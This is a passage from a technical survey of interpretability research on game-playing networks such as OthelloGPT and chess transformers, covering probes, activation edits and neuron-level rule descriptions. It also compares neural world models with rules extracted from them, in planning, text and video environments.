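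Li and colleagues made such edits by adjusting the activations in small steps until their nonlinear probe's output matched the new board. To count errors, they took the network's N most likely moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted every legal move missing from that list and every illegal move in it. The network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors against the new board without the edit and 0.12 with it. In a second test, which used edited boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have memorised the right moves for those boards, so this is strong evidence that it computes moves from an internal board.

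The "mine" and "yours" directions make the edit much simpler. Nanda and colleagues add one vector to the activations x at each layer:

x′ = x + αw

Here w is the probe's direction for the desired contents of the square, and α sets the strength of the edit. This single addition reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as well as the earlier method.

Edits can also explain a particular prediction. Li and colleagues edited the squares of a position one at a time and recorded how much each edit lowered the probability of the predicted move. In the network trained on random games, the squares with a large effect were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares also mattered, as would be expected if it had learned some strategy.

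The board is not necessarily stored as 192 unrelated facts. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe from one vector r for each square and one vector f for each of the three possible contents. For each position, the probe turns the activations into a table of numbers, B, and calculates

score(square, contents) = rᵀ B f

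The probe represents "C4 holds an opponent's disc" by combining a vector for C4 with a vector for "opponent's disc" that is the same for every square. It reached 99% accuracy with about 58% as many parameters as the separate linear probes. Edits based on it left almost no errors, even when the researchers changed several squares at once.

The internal board does not explain every prediction. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which all 64 squares became correct with the layer at which the predicted moves did. From around the middle of the game, the moves sometimes became correct first, and this happened more often as the game went on. Edits to the board still worked in late positions, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network may therefore combine its board with quicker cues, such as whether a square is empty. Near the end of a game, few squares are empty and each is more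 likely to be a legal move.

### Rules in single neurons

Probes and edits show that the network represents a board and uses it, but they don't show the rules that turn moves into a board, or the board into legal moves. In 2024, a team looked for those rules in individual neurons, and Singh and colleagues later automated that team's work.

*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* describes, for example, a small circuit for the left side of the fourth row. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are not blank, the circuit shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is a sensible guess, since the player who moved to A4 has often just captured a line of discs there. But this rule doesn't check how the line ends, so it sometimes marks a disc as the opponent's when it is not. Later layers usually correct the mistake.

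Other neurons detect the patterns that make a move legal. Each pattern is a straight line that starts at an empty square, continues through one or more of the opponent's discs and ends at one of the player's own. An Othello board has 1,036 such lines, counting every line of at least three squares once in each direction. This count includes lines that start on the four central squares, which are never empty. For each of the other 60 squares, between 15 and 18 patterns can make a move there legal.

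A neuron typically responds to several patterns that allow the same move. The team measured how well it detects them with the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R). P is the share of the neuron's activations that occur when one of its patterns is present, and R is the share of cases with such a pattern in which the neuron is active. A score of 1 means no false alarms and no misses. In three of the later layers, neurons that each correspond to a single move and scored above 0.99 covered 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns. With a threshold of 0.9, such neurons covered 90.6%.

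The team then switched off these neurons. In the middle and later layers, this reduced the probability of the associated move by an average of 1.5% and changed the probabilities of other moves by only 0.03%. The effect was specific but small, so no single neuron was essential. In the final layer, switching off such neurons raised the probability of the move by 15% on average, so they seem to suppress moves, perhaps to keep the probabilities of all legal moves equal. Other neurons responded mainly to the move number, which is useful because corners and edges become playable only later in the game.

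The team's best guess was that OthelloGPT uses a "bag of heuristics", many independent rules that each cover a small part of the board, but they could not rule out that the network had also learned a single compact algorithm.

Some readers doubted that a list of local rules is so different from an algorithm. A normal program for finding legal moves may consist of a few short loops, but a computer running it performs many small local checks. If a parallel machine did all the checks at once, an observer without the source code would see only the separate checks. On this view, a list of local rules can be an algorithm if a short description generates the whole list. Another reader pointed out that OthelloGPT has to work with partial estimates of the board, because by the time it has finished computing the board after one move, it is too late in the sequence of layers to use that board as the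 starting point for the next.

The reply is persuasive for the legal-move patterns, since one sentence generates all 1,036 of them. It is less persuasive for the A4 rule, which leaves out a condition that the real rule requires. The distinction also matters for checking a network. Tests would soon find a mistake in a general rule, because it would cause errors all over the board, but they could miss a mistake in a local rule, which might affect only one square in a few rare positions.

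### Turning neurons into written rules

Finding such rules by hand is slow, so Singh and colleagues trained a decision tree for each neuron, using positions from 6,000 games. A decision tree reaches a prediction, here the neuron's activation, through a series of yes-or-no questions. The questions could be about the contents of any square, the latest move and which discs it flipped. The trees had a depth of four, so each prediction took at most four questions.

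To turn a tree into a rule, the method keeps only the paths that end in high activation. It joins the answers along each path with AND, and joins the paths with OR. The description of a neuron might read:

(A4 is empty AND B4 is yours AND C4 is mine) OR (A4 is empty AND A5 is yours AND A6 is mine)

The researchers judged each tree by its R², the share of the variation in the neuron's activation that the tree predicts. They counted 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 as well described, with an R² above 0.7. Trees did better than two simpler methods, a weighted sum of a few features and a short list of rules.

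Singh and colleagues tested whether the descriptions capture what the neurons contribute. When they replaced the well-described neurons in whole layers with the outputs of their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they instead removed those neurons or fixed them at their average activation, accuracy dropped sharply. The trees therefore preserve most of what matters about these neurons. But they replace only part of the network, and they cannot play Othello without the other neurons and the attention heads, which were left unchanged.

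A second test was more specific. For each square, the researchers chose two patterns of three squares that make a move there legal, one diagonal and the other along a row or column. They used the trees to find the neurons that should respond to one pattern, and set those neurons to zero. If the descriptions are right, the move should become much less likely when it depends on that pattern and be less affected when it depends on the other, which serves as a control. The table shows how often the move's probability fell below a given fraction of its original value, for the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 block.

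| Probability after switching off the neurons | Move depends on the target pattern | Move depends on the control pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% of its original value | 0.344 | 0.079 |
| Below 5% | 0.239 | 0.040 |
| Below 1% | 0.077 | 0.0076 |

By the strictest measure, the effect is about ten times as strong for the target pattern, so the descriptions do identify neurons with the right function. But the move still kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two-thirds of target cases. Singh and colleagues infer that the network has other ways of predicting the same move. The contrast was weaker when they averaged over all 60 playable squares, including the 12 next to the centre. On that average, 5.8% of target cases and 1.5% of control cases fell below 1%.

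The trees describe the remaining 1,135 neurons in layer 5 poorly. Some may follow rules too long for the trees, since a tree of depth four can check only four conditions on any path and the longest pattern in Othello involves eight squares. Other neurons may respond to quantities that vary smoothly, or may make sense only as part of a group. The method also leaves out attention heads, and Singh and colleagues cite other work on circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move without following simple rules. Even in the neurons they describe well, the trees can leave up to 30% of the variation unexplained.

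### One network with two sets of rules

All these experiments used networks trained on one game. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks of the same design on equal mixtures of two games, without labels showing which game each trace came from. One variant of Othello flips only the two discs at the ends of a captured line, so it differs from the normal game only when a player captures three or more discs in a row. Another deletes captured discs and lets players move next to any of their own discs. A third keeps the normal rules but scrambles the names of the moves.

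The networks learned both games almost perfectly and did not store them separately. Probes from one game could edit the board in the other nearly as well as that game's own probes. With scrambled names, the directions for the two games looked unrelated until a single rotation brought them into close agreement. The network had evidently learned a structure common to both games despite their different names.

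A shared board creates a problem when the same moves are legal in both games but lead to different positions. The best prediction is then a mixture. If K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of legal moves in the two games, a move that is legal in both should have the probability

P(game 1 | moves so far) / K₁ + P(game 2 | moves so far) / K₂

and a move that is legal in only one game should have only the corresponding term. The network therefore has to estimate which game it is seeing.

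For normal Othello and the variant that flips only the end discs, Chawla and colleagues found a small circuit that does this. A block of neurons in layer 4 marks the squares on which the two games disagree, and a single attention head in layer 5 passes this information to that layer's neurons. The researchers tested the circuit on sequences that fitted both games. They measured the share of probability that went to normal Othello, counting only moves legal in one game but not the other. Steering the circuit could raise this share from 0.48 to 0.68 or reduce it to 0.01. Steering a different head in the same layer had no effect.

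Switching off this circuit, which determines which rules the network applies, reduced the total probability of legal moves only from 0.999 to 0.964. But it increased the probability of moves that are legal only in the wrong game about a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115. A researcher who checked only the internal board, or only the overall accuracy, could miss the circuit. In a rule model, the difference between the games would be visible in the rule for flipping discs.

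The network handled the variant with deleted discs differently. Random games of this variant soon contain moves that are illegal in normal Othello. Of 20 million training games, Chawla and colleagues expect only about 19 to fit both sets of rules after ten moves. When they gave the network longer sequences that fit both, it treated them as normal Othello. Probes for the normal board were about 99% accurate, but the accuracy of probes for the variant's board fell to 67%, although they work well on typical games of the variant. Steering in layer 5 no longer had any effect. Steering in layer 2 shifted the predictions towards the variant and raised the accuracy of the variant's board probes to 77%.

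## Do the explanations describe what the network does?

A probe can read information from a network even when the network doesn't use that information to make its predictions. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found this in a single-layer Othello network. The network chose legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read most of the board from its activations. But when the researchers edited the activations to match a different board, the network's predictions did not change to fit that board.

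According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), probes mainly show that information is present in the network, while interventions show that the network uses it.

Comparing networks with each other also doesn't show whether they use what they represent. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and looked for linear maps that turn one model's final-layer activations into another's. The matched activations were very similar, and the researchers regard this as stronger evidence of an internal board than probes give. But it is still only evidence that the board is present. All seven models had also learned to predict the same moves, so their final layers would probably be somewhat similar however they arrived at those moves.

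### Probes on 24 chess networks

The main evidence against reading too much into probes comes from Balogh and Jelasity. They trained 24 chess networks, one for each combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Each network had 12 layers and 86 million weights. Three datasets contained 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal games. The other three contained 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games the chess program Stockfish played against opponents of varying strength, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess.

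The simplest objective was to predict the next move in the record. The second was to spread probability evenly over the legal moves, so the network learned from all of them and not just the one a player chose. The other two added to each of these a board probe trained together with the network, which rewarded the network for making the board easy to read. For the 12 networks without a built-in probe, Balogh and Jelasity trained one afterwards on 50,000 games. All the probes were linear and read the last layer.

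If a network produces its moves using the board state that the probe reads, more of those moves should be legal when the probe can read the board more accurately. The table shows the results for the networks that learned to predict the next move.

| Training games | Squares read correctly, probe added afterwards | Squares read correctly, probe trained jointly | Legal moves without joint probe | Legal moves with joint probe |
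|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 84.2% | 98.3% | 96.34% | 96.12% |
| Random, 2 million | 91.8% | 100.0% | 99.14% | 98.83% |
| Random, 10 million | 95.5% | 100.0% | 99.86% | 99.85% |
| High-quality, 500,000 | 90.1% | 98.8% | 96.40% | 96.38% |
| Stockfish, 8 million | 96.4% | 100.0% | 99.77% | 99.75% |
| Lichess, 16 million | 97.0% | 100.0% | 99.85% | 99.83% |

The board became almost perfectly readable, but the share of legal moves fell slightly in every row. Across both objectives, it fell in 11 of 12 comparisons and rose by 0.04 percentage points in the other. So a network can have an excellent copy of the board in its last layer without making a larger share of legal moves. The accuracy figures for the probes added afterwards are also inflated by empty squares, which are common and easy to guess. Leaving out the empty squares that these probes correctly identified lowers their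 accuracy to between 56% and 93%.

In a second test, Balogh and Jelasity used gradients to find, for each position, the direction in which a small change to the last layer's activations would increase the probe's error fastest, and the corresponding direction for the move predictor's error. They compared the two by cosine distance, which is 0 for identical directions, 1 for directions at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. The averages for the 24 networks ranged from 0.966 to 1.000. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the probe and the move predictor rely on independent parts of the activations.

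That conclusion may be too strong. The average could also be close to 1 if the directions were similar in some positions and opposed in others, because the differences would cancel out. This is a particular risk with next-move prediction on random games, where the move predictor's direction depends on which legal move the player happened to pick.

In the third test, an attacker played White and tried to make the network break the rules by always choosing the legal move that made the probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible. This made the probes less accurate, but it was usually less effective at causing violations than playing random legal moves. Against the network that learned next-move prediction from 10 million random games, the attack caused a violation in 54% of games, and random moves did so in 67%. Random moves were more effective against all 12 networks trained on random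 games, and against 22 of the 24 networks that Balogh and Jelasity trained with another design, LLaMA.

Finally, they looked at the illegal moves that this attacker did provoke. If a network misreads the board and then follows the rules, its illegal move should be legal on the misread board. For the networks trained on the three largest datasets, between 2% and 19% of the illegal moves were legal on the board that the probe read. The share was higher for networks trained on the smaller datasets, and exceeded half in two of them.

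These low shares show that a misread board rarely explains the better networks' mistakes, but not that those networks ignore the board. A network could track every piece correctly and still apply a rule wrongly, for example by moving a piece that has to stay where it is to protect the king. Such a move would be illegal on both boards. Attempts to move a piece that cannot move were among the most common errors.

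Balogh and Jelasity also compared the moves to which each network gave at least 1% probability with the moves that were legal on the probe's board. The two sets often matched poorly, even when the probe's board was perfect. For networks trained on skilled play, part of this mismatch is to be expected, because they should give a low probability to moves that are legal but terrible.

### Why edits work in other networks

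Unlike the successful edits to OthelloGPT, none of these tests changes a network's internal representation of the board. The two sets of results could differ because of the game, the training data, the layer or the kind of test.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two chess networks, with 8 and 16 layers, and successfully edited their internal representations of the board, so the game is not the reason. In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's vector for that piece from the activations, leaving the record of moves unchanged. The network then produced five moves. For the larger network, 92% of these moves were legal on the board without the piece, compared with about 41% without the edit.

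Part of this success could come from the edit simply discouraging the network from moving that piece. But only 85.4% of the moves were legal on the original board, so at least 6.6% were legal only on the edited one. Karvonen gives the example of a queen moving to the deleted pawn's square. The edit therefore also affected how the network moved other pieces. As a side effect, it made the positions of other pawns less distinct.

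The source of the games does not explain the difference either, because Karvonen's networks learned from the same 16 million Lichess games that Balogh and Jelasity used. The number of games may matter. Karvonen notes that edits worked poorly on an Othello network trained on about 133,000 human games, and suspects that the training set was too small. But a small dataset can't account for the results of Balogh and Jelasity, who found little connection between board and moves even with their largest datasets.

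The choice of layer is a much more plausible explanation. Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer, where edits fail even in networks in which edits to earlier layers succeed. When Karvonen edited one layer at a time in the 8-layer network, 85.5% of moves were legal on the new board after an edit to layer 5, but only 42.5% after an edit to layer 8, about the same as with no edit.

Hazineh and colleagues found the same pattern in an 8-layer Othello network. They took two possible moves from one position and edited the network's activations after the second move to represent the board after the first. If the network used this board representation, its predictions should have shifted to those for the first move. The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, although probes there identified 99.5% of squares correctly.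 Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network finishes computing the board by the middle layers and uses it there to work out the moves, so the board is still present in the last layer but no longer used. This may also be why edits failed in their one-layer network, where the only layer is also the last.

Chawla and colleagues found a similar limit in the network that had learned Othello under two sets of move names. At every layer except the last, rotating its activations switched it from one set of names to the other with almost no loss of accuracy.

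Probe accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to where a network uses its board representation. Even in the right layers, one edit may not be enough to change the network's predictions. Nanda and colleagues had to edit several layers of OthelloGPT, perhaps because later layers can still use information from before the edit, or because the network partly undoes it.

The tests also measure different things. Edits show whether changing the board inside a network *can* change its moves, while Balogh and Jelasity test whether mistakes in the probe's board coincide with the network's own mistakes. Both sets of results could be right about the same network if it works out most moves from a board in its middle layers and breaks the rules for other reasons. The most direct way to find out would be to edit the middle layers of their 24 networks. Until someone does, their results are good evidence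 that we can't use a last-layer probe to predict when a network will break the rules, but weak evidence that the network doesn't use a board.

In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that even a successful edit can misrepresent how the network normally behaves, because it may work by activating a pathway that is usually dormant. They called this an "interpretability illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that this definition of an illusion also covers explanations that most people would accept. They attribute the examples found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions. The OthelloGPT edits are less open to Makelov and colleagues' objection than most, since they produced the right moves on many different boards, but they don't rule out other routes to the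 same moves.

### Several explanations for one network

Even if an explanation passes every test, other explanations may pass too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could check nearly every candidate explanation in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse.

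The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85 perfect ones. They then tried to label each neuron in a circuit with a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that matched its activity. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels each, so there were about 45,500 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons.

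They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons whose activity could represent the intermediate steps. They tested each match by intervention. If changing a step in the algorithm would change the answer, changing the matching neurons had to change the network's output in the same way. They found 159 perfect matches in total, with at least one for each algorithm, so a perfect score on an intervention test did not show which algorithm the network was using.

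As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. This is mildly encouraging for game networks, which have to handle many kinds of position with the same weights, but those networks are also vastly larger.

Méloux and colleagues accept that rival explanations may be harmless if the aim is only to predict or control a network. Whether that holds for games depends on how many positions anyone can test. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, so choosing the wrong explanation leads to no wrong predictions. Chess and Othello have far more positions than anyone can check, so two explanations could agree on every tested position and still disagree about whether the network will make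 an illegal move in the next one.

Later work has looked for the same problem in real language models, with mixed results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits are not unique in models with up to 1.4 billion weights, but that circuits with different parts can be interchangeable. If so, many of the rival explanations describe the same mechanism in different parts of the network. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found circuits that were not interchangeable. The two results may disagree less than they seem to, since the first study changed the inputs and the second changed the researchers' methods.

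*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes testing every subset of particular groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. If game networks are similar, explanations of them will be least certain in positions where the network's confidence is low.

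Stricter tests can rule out some rival explanations. Suppose either of two pathways, A or B, is enough to produce a move. A circuit with only A reproduces the move perfectly, and so does one with only B. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that interventions on single components restore a unique answer in this case. An explanation that mentions only A implies that the move should disappear when researchers switch A off, but it remains because B still produces it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes missed pathways like this as a general weakness of such explanations. For example, Singh and colleagues inferred extra routes to the same move in OthelloGPT.

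Another approach is to check whether an explanation is stable. Replacing the examples used to find a circuit with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes guarantees against this. But there is still no standard score for fidelity. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists the lack of accepted measures among the field's main problems, and *Explanation Multiplicity* cites evidence that seemingly minor details of the method can greatly change existing scores.

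### Stand-ins that fail on new data

Researchers often explain a network by replacing part of it with something simpler, such as the decision trees that stood in for OthelloGPT's neurons. If the network still gives the same answers, the replacement appears to capture what that part does. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether simplified models still match the original network on unfamiliar data.

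They trained small transformers to close brackets correctly in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To choose the right closing bracket, a network has to find the matching opening one, which may be far back in the sequence. The networks chose almost perfectly, even for bracket arrangements that were not in the training data. When the nesting went deeper than ten, they were right about 75% of the time.

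The researchers then simplified the attention head that finds the matching bracket. One method compressed the numbers the head uses to as few as four dimensions. On familiar arrangements, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new arrangements, its predictions often differed because the original still worked and the simplified network did not, so anyone who relied on it would have underestimated the original. The simplified network seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and lost finer details that the original needed.

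Another method forced the head to attend only to the position it weighted most. The simplified model also matched the original on new arrangements. It differed only on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate than the network. For someone looking for broken rules, this is the worse kind of mismatch because the simplified model hides them.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. The stand-ins matched the networks less well on other programming languages, but no less well on Java with deeper nesting. The gaps were widest for tasks that need an exact rule, such as closing a bracket or repeating a name from earlier in the program. In the most extreme case, simplifying a single attention head left 75% of predictions for repeated names unchanged in Java, and as few as 61% in another language.

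Predicting legal moves also depends on exact rules, so explanations of game networks may have the same weakness. A tree that describes one of OthelloGPT's neurons well in ordinary games could be wrong in a rare position. This is easy to test in games, because a program can generate as many unusual legal positions as needed and count how often the simplified model and the network disagree. Using such positions to build the simplified model should also help. Friedman and colleagues doubt that this would always be enough, because a feature that matters a great deal in unfamiliar cases can show up only weakly in the activations, and a simplification is then likely to discard it.

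## Which predicts the game more accurately?

A model that gets 99% of its predictions right sounds nearly perfect, but a game can last for hundreds of steps. If a model errs on each step with probability ε, and its errors are independent, the chance of t correct steps in a row is

(1 − ε)ᵗ

With ε = 0.01 and t = 200, the chance of making no errors is about 13%. To get through 200 steps without an error 90% of the time, a model needs a one-step accuracy of about 99.95%. Small differences in one-step accuracy therefore matter a great deal when planning with the model.

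One error can also lead to more, because the simulation may then continue from a situation that would never arise in the game. The survey *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) covers several remedies, including shorter simulations and estimates of the model's uncertainty, but none removes the problem.

An exactly correct program avoids it because ε is zero. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, tested this on three small simulated worlds, including one that models a software team's backlog. A language model wrote a program for each world, and these programs predicted all 24 test runs of 20 steps exactly. When a language model predicted the states one at a time instead, it got none of the 24 runs right. However, the programs were written from a description of the rules in words, not from traces. When a smaller language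 model wrote the programs, all of them passed the automatic checks, but none was exactly right.

The formula is only a rough guide for rule models, because their errors are not independent. A wrong rule causes an error every time the situation it covers comes up, and only then. The programs for Hand of War, the invented card game described earlier, got 98.1% of new moves right, so the formula gives a 68% chance of 20 correct moves in a row. But if all the errors came from one mishandled card, the programs would make no errors in any game where nobody played that card.

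A model with more accurate one-step predictions can be worse at planning. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of a neural world model on a planning task called TwoRoom. The version with the most accurate one-step predictions reached the more distant goals in 12% of attempts, while a less accurate version reached them in 54%. The versions also differed in how much of the past they took as input, which may explain the result.

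### A network and the rules inside it

The closest thing to a matched test comes from a 2025 paper (since revised) by Núñez-Molina and colleagues. It compares neural networks with rules extracted from them, so both come from the same traces.

Their networks have to decide whether each action in a trace is legal without ever seeing a state. This is possible because a fact keeps its value until an action changes it. For each precondition, a network can look for the last action that changed that fact and check whether it made the fact true or false. For example, a Blocksworld trace might contain

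*pick up A, stack A on B, stack A on C*

The third action requires the hand to be holding A. The last action that changed this fact was *stack A on B*, which made it false, so the third action is illegal.

Attention heads can do this lookup. The head for a fact p needs to know three things:

- whether the current action requires p
- which earlier actions change p
- whether each of those makes p true or false

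The head finds the most recent action that changes p. If the current action requires p and the earlier action made it false, the current action is illegal. Heads for different facts can work in parallel. Núñez-Molina and colleagues prove that a transformer with this kind of attention can represent any set of STRIPS rules for a fixed list of facts and actions.

Ordinary attention makes the lookup awkward. It gives some weight to every earlier action, so the one that matters may lose influence as the trace gets longer. Another type, stick-breaking attention, works backwards from the current action. If sⱼ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well action j matches what the head is looking for, and the current action is number i, action j receives the weight

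sⱼ × (1 − sⱼ₊₁) × … × (1 − sᵢ₋₁)

A perfect match takes all the remaining weight and leaves nothing for earlier actions, so the most recent match wins.

The researchers built two networks with stick-breaking attention. In the STRIPS Transformer, each head represents one fact and learns three numbers for each action, one for each item in the list above. After training, the researchers round these numbers to 0 or 1 and read the rules directly from them. The SB Transformer has a more ordinary design, and its weights don't correspond to rules in this way. The researchers compared it with two standard transformers, which differ in how they encode the order of the actions. The "sinusoidal" network adds a fixed pattern of waves for each position, and the "rotary" network uses rotations that reflect the distance between actions.

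The five types of problem were Blocksworld, a car ferry, a sliding-tile puzzle, a maze and parcel deliveries. For each one, the networks trained on 100,000 traces of up to 50 actions, with every action labelled possible or impossible. The test traces had up to 200 actions. The larger maze needed training traces of up to 200 actions, so its test traces had up to 400. A trace counted as correct only if the network classified every action in it correctly.

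The next table gives the results for the larger version of each problem. Its last three columns give the share of planning problems that a standard planner solved with rules extracted from the long test traces.

| Problem | Traces correct: sinusoidal | Traces correct: rotary | Traces correct: SB | Problems solved: sinusoidal | Problems solved: rotary | Problems solved: SB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
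| Blocksworld | 24% | 36% | 99.8% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Ferry | 26% | 53% | 99.9% | 0% | 25% | 100% |
| Sliding tiles | 25% | 40% | 99.7% | 1% | 2% | 100% |
| Maze | 51% | 58% | 95.8% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| Deliveries | 28% | 41% | 98.7% | 0% | 32% | 100% |

Rules extracted from the short training traces did far better. They solved every planning problem in four of the five domains and 98% of those in the maze, regardless of which of the three networks they came from.

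On four of the problems, every length from 0 to 200 was equally likely in the test traces, so about a quarter of them were no longer than the training traces. The sinusoidal network scored between 24% and 28% on these problems. In the maze, where half the test traces were within the training length, it scored 51%. It seems to have classified traces of familiar length correctly and failed on almost everything longer. Its errors must have become much more common beyond the training lengths, because at its training error rate on Blocksworld it would still have classified more than 97% of the test traces correctly.

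### Why the rules can beat their network

To extract rules from the SB Transformer and the two standard networks, the researchers query each network about every fact. The query for a fact p is an artificial action, *test-p*, which is legal only when p is true and changes nothing. The training traces end with these actions, so the networks learn to classify them along with the ordinary ones. The researchers count p as true whenever a network classifies *test-p* as legal.

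They then take a vote over all the occurrences of each action. Preconditions need the 95% majority mentioned earlier. For effects, they choose the most common of three outcomes, depending on whether the action usually makes the fact true, makes it false or leaves it unchanged.

Suppose *stack A on B* occurs 1,000 times in the traces, and the network wrongly reports in 20 of those cases that B is not clear. B still appears clear in 98% of cases, so the learned precondition is exactly right, and the planner can apply it without error however long the game lasts.

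This works only if the mistakes are rare or scattered. In the long test traces, more than half of the steps come after the fiftieth action, where the standard networks are unreliable. If a network often gets a fact wrong in those later steps, a true precondition can easily fall below the 95% threshold. The most common outcome may also be wrong, and adding more traces of the same length won't correct it.

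The networks and the rules were also tested differently. A network had to classify every action in a long trace, while the rules only had to support a planner, and the plans were fairly short. In the larger Blocksworld, plans found with the SB Transformer's rules averaged 27 actions and never exceeded 54. Rules with a small flaw could pass such a test, although exactly correct rules would classify traces of any length correctly.

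The extraction also had help from the test actions, which came from the true list of facts. The researchers therefore already knew what a state consists of and only had to find out how actions depend on the facts and change them. Without the test actions, the SB Transformer could classify traces as possible or impossible but would provide no facts to vote on. The test actions also improved the network itself, raising its accuracy on test traces from 87% to 98.5% in one version of the larger Blocksworld, with 100 possible starting states.

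The experiment also did not include a symbolic learner that learns directly from the traces. SIFT, the algorithm described earlier, would be too slow because its running time grows exponentially with the number of action types. In these traces, *stack A on B* and *stack A on C* count as unrelated actions, so the larger Blocksworld has 128 action types.

### When the symbolic side does worse

Extracted rules can also be less accurate than the network they came from. In a version of the larger maze with 50 possible starting states, the SB Transformer's test accuracy rounded to 100%, but its rules solved only 64% of the planning problems. The planner found no plan for the others, so Núñez-Molina and colleagues suspect that the rules forbid some legal moves. This could happen if a fact was true by coincidence every time a move occurred in the traces, because the vote would make that fact a precondition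 of the move. With 100 starting states, the rules solved 99% of the problems.

Building the form of the rules into the network did not guarantee success either. When traces of the larger maze described the starting state fact by fact, the STRIPS Transformer classified only 2% of test traces correctly, against 96% for the SB Transformer, and its rules solved none of the planning problems. It classified only 16% of its training traces correctly, so it had not learned the maze during training. The network can represent the maze's rules exactly, but the researchers think its design makes training harder. In other cases it fit its training traces well, and it usually did well on the test traces too. In the smaller ferry problem with 100 starting states, for example, it scored 100% on training traces, test traces and planning.

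Results from text environments are just as mixed. *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* reports how well networks and rule sets, each used alone, answered the same multiple-choice questions about what happens next. The questions came from ScienceWorld (simple science experiments), WebShop (a simulated online shop) and PlanCraft (the crafting tasks mentioned earlier). The networks were two small language models, Llama with 1 billion weights and Qwen with 4 billion, fine-tuned on all the training traces.

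| Environment | Llama network | Rules paired with Llama | Qwen network | Rules paired with Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 64.4% | 54.7% | 68.3% | 58.4% |
| WebShop | 47.5% | 91.5% | 47.3% | 90.8% |
| PlanCraft | 80.5% | 81.2% | 90.1% | 77.0% |

Each rule is a Python function that raises or lowers the score of a possible answer. The rules did best where the answer depends on an exact check. On WebShop's questions about searching, the rules scored 100% and both networks scored 0%. Zero is worse than guessing on multiple-choice questions, so the networks must have consistently scored a wrong answer highest. The networks did better on ScienceWorld, which needs more general knowledge about the physical world.

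This comparison is not fully matched. A larger language model, GPT-5-mini, wrote the rules after looking at the networks' mistakes on a separate set of questions. The researchers kept a rule only if it improved the combined score of the network and the rules, so the rule sets were not designed to work alone. The combined systems beat the fully trained networks in five of the six cases, but for Qwen on PlanCraft the network alone was slightly better.

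### Learning from video

In the experiments so far, the learners received actions or text. A rule learner that starts from video must first work out what the objects are. *Finite Automata Extraction* (Goel, Guzdial and Sarkar, 2025) uses a neural network for this step. The network divides each frame into a grid and assigns each cell to one of a small set of recurring images, such as a ghost. A program then searches for if-then rules that describe how each image behaves.

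They tested the method on a shooting game, River Raid, and a simplified Pac-Man with one ghost on an 8×8 map. One baseline, GameGAN, is a neural network that generates the next frame. The other, Game Engine Learning, is symbolic and also searches for if-then rules. The table gives each method's error in predicting the next frame of a new video from the true current frame. Lower is better.

| Method | Type | Pac-Man | River Raid |
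|---|---|---|---|
| GameGAN | Neural | 40.6 | 144.2 |
| Game Engine Learning | Symbolic | 6.9 | 82.9 |
| Finite Automata Extraction | Rules, with a neural network to find objects | 7.1 | 83.0 |

The large gap between GameGAN and the other two is only weak evidence against neural models. Goel and colleagues report that GameGAN had too little video to learn to predict better than random, so the result mostly reflects how much data GameGAN needs.

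The comparison with Game Engine Learning is more informative, because that method just repeated the previous frame. By this measure, the new method was no better than assuming that nothing changes. But it did learn some rules, which the error score doesn't reflect. Two of its four Pac-Man programs were correct, including one that makes the ghost chase the player and turn blue when the player eats a power pellet. The programs for the blue ghost and for the eyes that remain after the player eats it were wrong. Both involve random behaviour, which the rule language cannot express. When the model ran on its own predictions, its images diverged from the real game as soon as a blue ghost or a pair of eyes appeared.

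### Games with chance

When a game involves chance, a good model should give each outcome the right probability. If a zombie may step left or right at random, even the true rules can't predict which it will do, so a perfect model will fail any test that requires an exact match.

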